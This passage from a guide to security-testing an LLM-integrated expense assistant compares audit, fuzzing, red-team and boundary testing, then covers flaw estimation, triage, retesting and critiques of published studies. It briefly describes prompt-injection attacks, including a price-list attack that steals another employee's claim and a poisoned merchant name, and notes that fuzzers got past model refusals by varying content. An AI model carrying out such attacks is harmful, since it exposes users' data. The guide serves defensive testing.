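| Where the flaws are | Planted | Audit | Fuzzing | Red-team testing | Boundary testing | Found by any method |
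|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 14 | 11 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 13 |
| Prompts and tools | 10 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| Multi-step behaviour | 10 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| Media channels | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| All | 40 | 18 | 14 | 15 | 6 | 34 |
| New, counting from left to right | – | 18 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 34 |

The audit finds 18 of the 40 flaws. Fuzzing finds 14, including 6 that the audit missed. Red-team testing adds another 6 and boundary testing adds 4, bringing the total to 34. The combined recall is 85%, while no single method exceeds 45%.

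If the methods' detections were independent, the expected recall would be

1 − (1 − 18/40)(1 − 14/40)(1 − 15/40)(1 − 6/40) = 81%.

The actual result is slightly better because the methods find different kinds of flaws. Boundary testing finds only six flaws, but it is the only method that finds four of them. If all four methods had mainly found the same easy code flaws, the combined recall would have been well below 81%.

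The "new" row is a poor guide to which method to cut, because its figures depend on the order in which the methods are counted. If they are counted from right to left, boundary testing adds 6 new flaws, red-team testing 14, fuzzing 9 and the audit only 5, even though the audit's 18 findings are the same.

To set the budget, the team should instead count the flaws it would miss if it dropped one method and kept the other three. Here it would miss 5 without the audit, 3 without fuzzing, 5 without red-team testing and 4 without boundary testing. Severity matters too, because one of the three that only fuzzing finds could be the flaw that lets an outsider delete claims.

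### Estimating how many flaws remain

With a real application, nobody knows the total. Ecologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. A team can treat the audit and fuzzing as two catches:

estimated total = (found by audit × found by fuzzing) / found by both.

In the example, the two methods found 8 flaws in common, so the estimated total is 18 × 14 / 8 = 31.5. The true total is 40, and the full programme has already found 34.

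The formula assumes that fuzzing is equally likely to find flaws the audit found and flaws it missed, but fuzzing finds 8 of the audit's 18 flaws (44%) and only 6 of the other 22 (27%). Some code flaws are easy for both methods to find, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. Neither method finds any of the media flaws, so their results give no evidence that those flaws exist.

Estimating each type of flaw separately can help. For code flaws, the formula gives 11 × 9 / 7 = 14.1, which is almost exactly the true number. For prompt and tool flaws, it gives 7 × 2 / 1 = 14 when the true number is 10, because one shared flaw is too few for a reliable estimate. It gives no estimate for multi-step or media flaws, because the overlap is zero.

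Even if the assumption held, chance could move the overall estimate by about nine flaws in either direction. Giving the fuzzer the auditor's list of sinks makes the estimate worse, because the fuzzer will then find more of the flaws the auditor also found, and the estimated total will be too low. A team that wants this estimate has to run the two methods separately first, and should treat the result as a rough lower limit.

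The planted flaws give another estimate of how many real flaws remain. If the same programme finds 85% of the planted flaws and 17 real ones in the assistant, there would be about 20 real flaws in total, with about three still undiscovered. This estimate works only if real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones.

### Triage and duplicates

The four testers in the example submit 53 correct reports about 34 flaws, plus any false alarms. During triage, somebody has to decide which reports are real, which describe the same flaw, and which flaws to repair first.

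The team should group reports by cause, as it does when measuring recall. For example, the auditor may report that the query tool doesn't check the employee number, while the red team reports that it obtained Ana's claim and the boundary tester reports obtaining it with a doctored receipt. All three reports come from one flaw, so the team opens one repair ticket and keeps all three tests. A single report can also need several tickets, as with the price-list attack, which relied on a missing check, an unrestricted page-fetching tool and a steerable model.

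False alarms waste time. They are also a main reason developers ignore or abandon static analysers, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on LLMs that review the analysers' output. The paper cites industrial systems in which an LLM removed most false alarms while keeping most real flaws. It also cites work in which general coding agents removed most false alarms but risked discarding real vulnerabilities. TaintP2X's pruning had the same drawback.

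A team can let an LLM rank the reports, but a person should read any report whose sink could cause a harm in the threat model before the team closes it. Another method can settle many cases. For example, an assumed-breach call that changes a claim confirms the auditor's report in a few minutes, though a fuzzer's failure to reach the sink doesn't refute the report.

A reported flaw that nobody planted may still be real. The colleague who planted the 40 flaws may have overlooked one that was already there. Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022), in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, advise testers to examine apparent false positives carefully, because the techniques used to build the benchmark may have missed real flaws.

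OWASP prioritises findings in agents by how much the agent can do on its own, whether the effect persists across sessions, whether it can spread to other agents, and whether anyone can undo it. By this standard, a malicious merchant name saved in the claims database is more serious than the same text on a page that the assistant fetches once. OWASP also tells testers to assume attackers know the published attacks, and not to dismiss a severe outcome because it was rare in testing.

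Detection can lower a vulnerability's priority if people can respond in time. An alert about an altered claim may be enough if the company pays claims weekly and can restore the record before the next payment. But the company cannot retrieve leaked bank details, however quickly it receives an alert.

### Whether a refusal counts as a fix

Suppose a developer responds to the stolen claim by adding a stronger instruction to the prompt. The red team repeats its attack 30 times and the model refuses every time. The query tool still lets the model retrieve any employee's claims, so the flaw remains.

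OWASP applies the same reasoning to document search. If the search component returns text the user has no right to see, it fails the test even when the model does not use the text, because the data has already crossed the trust boundary. Testers should therefore check the component directly, using the access rights of different users.

A retest should also vary the malicious content, since ChainFuzzer often got past a refusal that way. Wu and colleagues warn that refusals can encourage developers to rely on the model as their main defence, and they recommend putting controls at the tools:

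- A tool that runs commands should fill validated arguments into a fixed command, and a tool that fetches pages should accept only permitted hosts.
- Tools should pass each other structured data labelled with its origin, so that a later tool can't pick up a web page's text and treat it as a command.
- The program should check those labels just before a dangerous operation and reject values that came from an untrusted source.

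Some flaws cannot be repaired by a change that works whatever the model returns. If the assistant sometimes states the wrong spending limit, for example, the developer may only be able to add better instructions or a filter. The team can record such a flaw as "reduced", with the measured rate and number of runs, and reserve "fixed" for flaws repaired by a change that does not depend on the model's output. If the company accepts a flaw, the record should name the person who made that decision.

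Every repair also needs a test that ordinary use still works, which OWASP calls positive testing. A filter that rejects all receipts would stop every doctored one, but employees could no longer submit claims.

### Retesting after changes

The team should write a regression test for each confirmed flaw and repeat it later to check that the flaw has not returned. Many flaws need two tests. For the stolen claim, one test sends a hand-written call for Ana's record to the query tool and passes if the tool rejects it. This test involves no model and takes less than a second, so it can run after every code change. The other test repeats the whole price-list attack through the assistant and needs many runs because the model's responses vary.

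| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A tool's code | Static audit of the changed code; hand-written calls; fuzzing of that tool's sinks |
| A prompt template or tool description | Review of placeholders and safeguards; repeated attacks through the assistant |
| The model or its version | Repeated attacks, parity tests and ordinary questions; some new red-team work |
| Resizing, transcription or document software | Parity tests; fuzzing of the decoder |
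| A new tool or wider permissions | Threat model, audit and hand-written calls, then new red-team work |
| Nothing, as far as the team knows | All regression tests, on a schedule |

Changing the model does not change the SQL code, so the team has no reason to repeat the audit of that code. But a new model can change any behaviour that depends on the model's choices, so attacks that used to fail may now succeed. Rerunning only the old attacks is a weak test of the new model, because different wordings may now work better.

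The last row is necessary because a provider can change a model without telling its customers, and attackers learn new techniques. OWASP recommends running the tests regularly, at least before deployment, and reviewing the selection of attacks as the state of the art changes.

A large set of repeated attacks needs a sensible pass mark. Running 34 attacks 29 times each gives 986 runs. If every attack still worked 1% of the time, the chance of no successes would be about 1 in 20,000. A rule that forbids any success would then block almost every release, and people would soon be rerunning the tests until they got a clean result.

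For flaws marked "reduced", the team can set a maximum attack success rate and a number of test runs in advance. If a single successful attack would expose a colleague's claims, the maximum should be zero, and the team should achieve that by repairing the tool.

### Budget and release criteria

Two testers with two weeks have 20 person-days. A reasonable first plan for the expense assistant would be three days for the scope and test copy, four for the audit, three for fuzzing, two for boundary testing, five for red-team work, and three for triage and retesting. This split is a judgement, and the team should adjust it to the application. For example, an assistant that accepts only typed text needs no image testing, and one with thirty tools needs a longer audit.

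Most of the fuzzing allowance is for setup and reading the results. ChainFuzzer reported its first flaw after about 19 minutes on average, so an early run can supply traces during the audit. Teams often forget to budget for retesting. If one run through the assistant costs five cents, the 986 runs cost about $49, which is cheap enough to repeat after every model change.

When a method stops revealing new flaws, the testers may make better use of the remaining days by switching to another. They should first check that the method hasn't simply stalled, for example because the fuzzer keeps sending variants of one question.

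The team should write its release criteria before testing begins, when nobody yet knows which result would delay the launch. For the expense assistant, they might be:

- Every tool rejects a hand-written call that exceeds the logged-in employee's rights.
- No known flaw lets model output change the structure of a database command or alter a claim.
- Every flaw marked "reduced" stays below its agreed rate in the agreed number of runs.
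- Every cell in the coverage table has a result, or a named manager has accepted the gap in writing.
- Ordinary questions, receipts and voice notes work as well as they did before the repairs.

The number of flaws found is a bad criterion for passing an application. A careful team may find 30 flaws in an application that a careless team would have passed after finding two.

### Published programmes

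No published study appears to apply all four methods to the same LLM-integrated application and report what each one found. *LLMs in DevSecOps* (2026), which maps research on language models across the stages of secure software development, counts only five main studies at the testing stage, including the one on AgentFuzz. Several of the five combine a language model with conventional program analysis, which is still far short of combining all four methods. OWASP recommends combining AI red-teaming with conventional security testing and describes how to do so, but its guidance does not measure the benefit.

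Radanliev (2025) comes closest in ambition to a single testing programme with *Collaborative penetration testing suite for emerging generative AI algorithms*. The suite includes static code analysis, scanners that attack a running web application (partly by fuzzing), monitoring inside the running program, and AI-driven red-team simulations. It also includes tamper-proof blockchain logging and encryption meant to resist quantum computers, but these protect a system rather than find flaws in it.

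The paper claims that the suite identified and fixed over 300 vulnerabilities, but its counts are inconsistent:

| Part of the suite | Vulnerabilities according to the paper | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Static and dynamic testing | 165 in the results; "300+" in a summary table | The detailed counts are 112 and 53 |
| Monitoring inside the program | 87 | – |
| Blockchain logging | 500 | These are log entries, which include repairs and system changes |
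| Quantum-resistant encryption | 260 | The paper describes tests of encryption but does not explain this count |
| Red-team simulations | 3, 20 or 105 | The cost figures imply 3, a summary table gives 20, and a chart gives 105 |

The figure of 105 is also the sum of two success rates in the paper, 65% for simulated phishing and 40% for adversarial inputs. That may be a coincidence, but nothing else in the results explains the figure.

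These errors matter because Radanliev uses the counts to compare costs. Red-team simulations appear to cost $46,000 per vulnerability and blockchain logging only $430. The red-team figure would be $6,900 with 20 vulnerabilities and about $1,300 with 105. The logging figure doesn't measure the cost of detection, because a log records flaws that something else has found. A manager who relied on this comparison could drop red-teaming in favour of logging.

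The paper is also weak evidence about LLM-integrated applications. The dynamic tests covered five web applications and found mostly ordinary web flaws, such as SQL injection and cross-site scripting. In a pilot at a financial firm, simulations revealed five attack paths "involving prompt injection in forecasting LLMs and manipulated training datasets", but Radanliev doesn't say how many of the five involved prompt injection. None of the tests used image or audio inputs.

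Radanliev proposes public vulnerability databases for benchmarking but reports no recall against a set of known flaws. He claims that the simulations found 20 flaws that traditional methods had missed, but doesn't otherwise report how far the components' findings overlapped. So a reader can't calculate, as in the 40-flaw example, what the combination added.

The closest controlled comparison used conventional software. Elder and colleagues applied four techniques to OpenMRS, an open-source medical records system with almost four million lines of code. Static analysis and dynamic scanning were automated. The other two techniques were manual penetration testing, which followed written test cases, and exploratory testing, in which people followed their own ideas.

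Static analysis found the most vulnerabilities, exploratory testing found more severe ones, and each technique found some that the other three missed. Manual testing found about as many vulnerabilities per hour as the automated tools, or more. Earlier studies by Austin and colleagues of smaller medical systems also found that static analysis detected the most vulnerabilities and that no technique was sufficient alone, but in those studies the automated tools were faster.

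These results support combining methods and reserving some of the testing effort for human exploration. They don't provide percentages for the expense assistant, because OpenMRS is a single application with no language model, and students with little security experience did much of the testing. The amount of work involved may explain why nobody has repeated the study for LLM-integrated applications. Four graduate students put in a combined 11 months of full-time and 20 months of part-time work, and the study also used coursework from 63 students.
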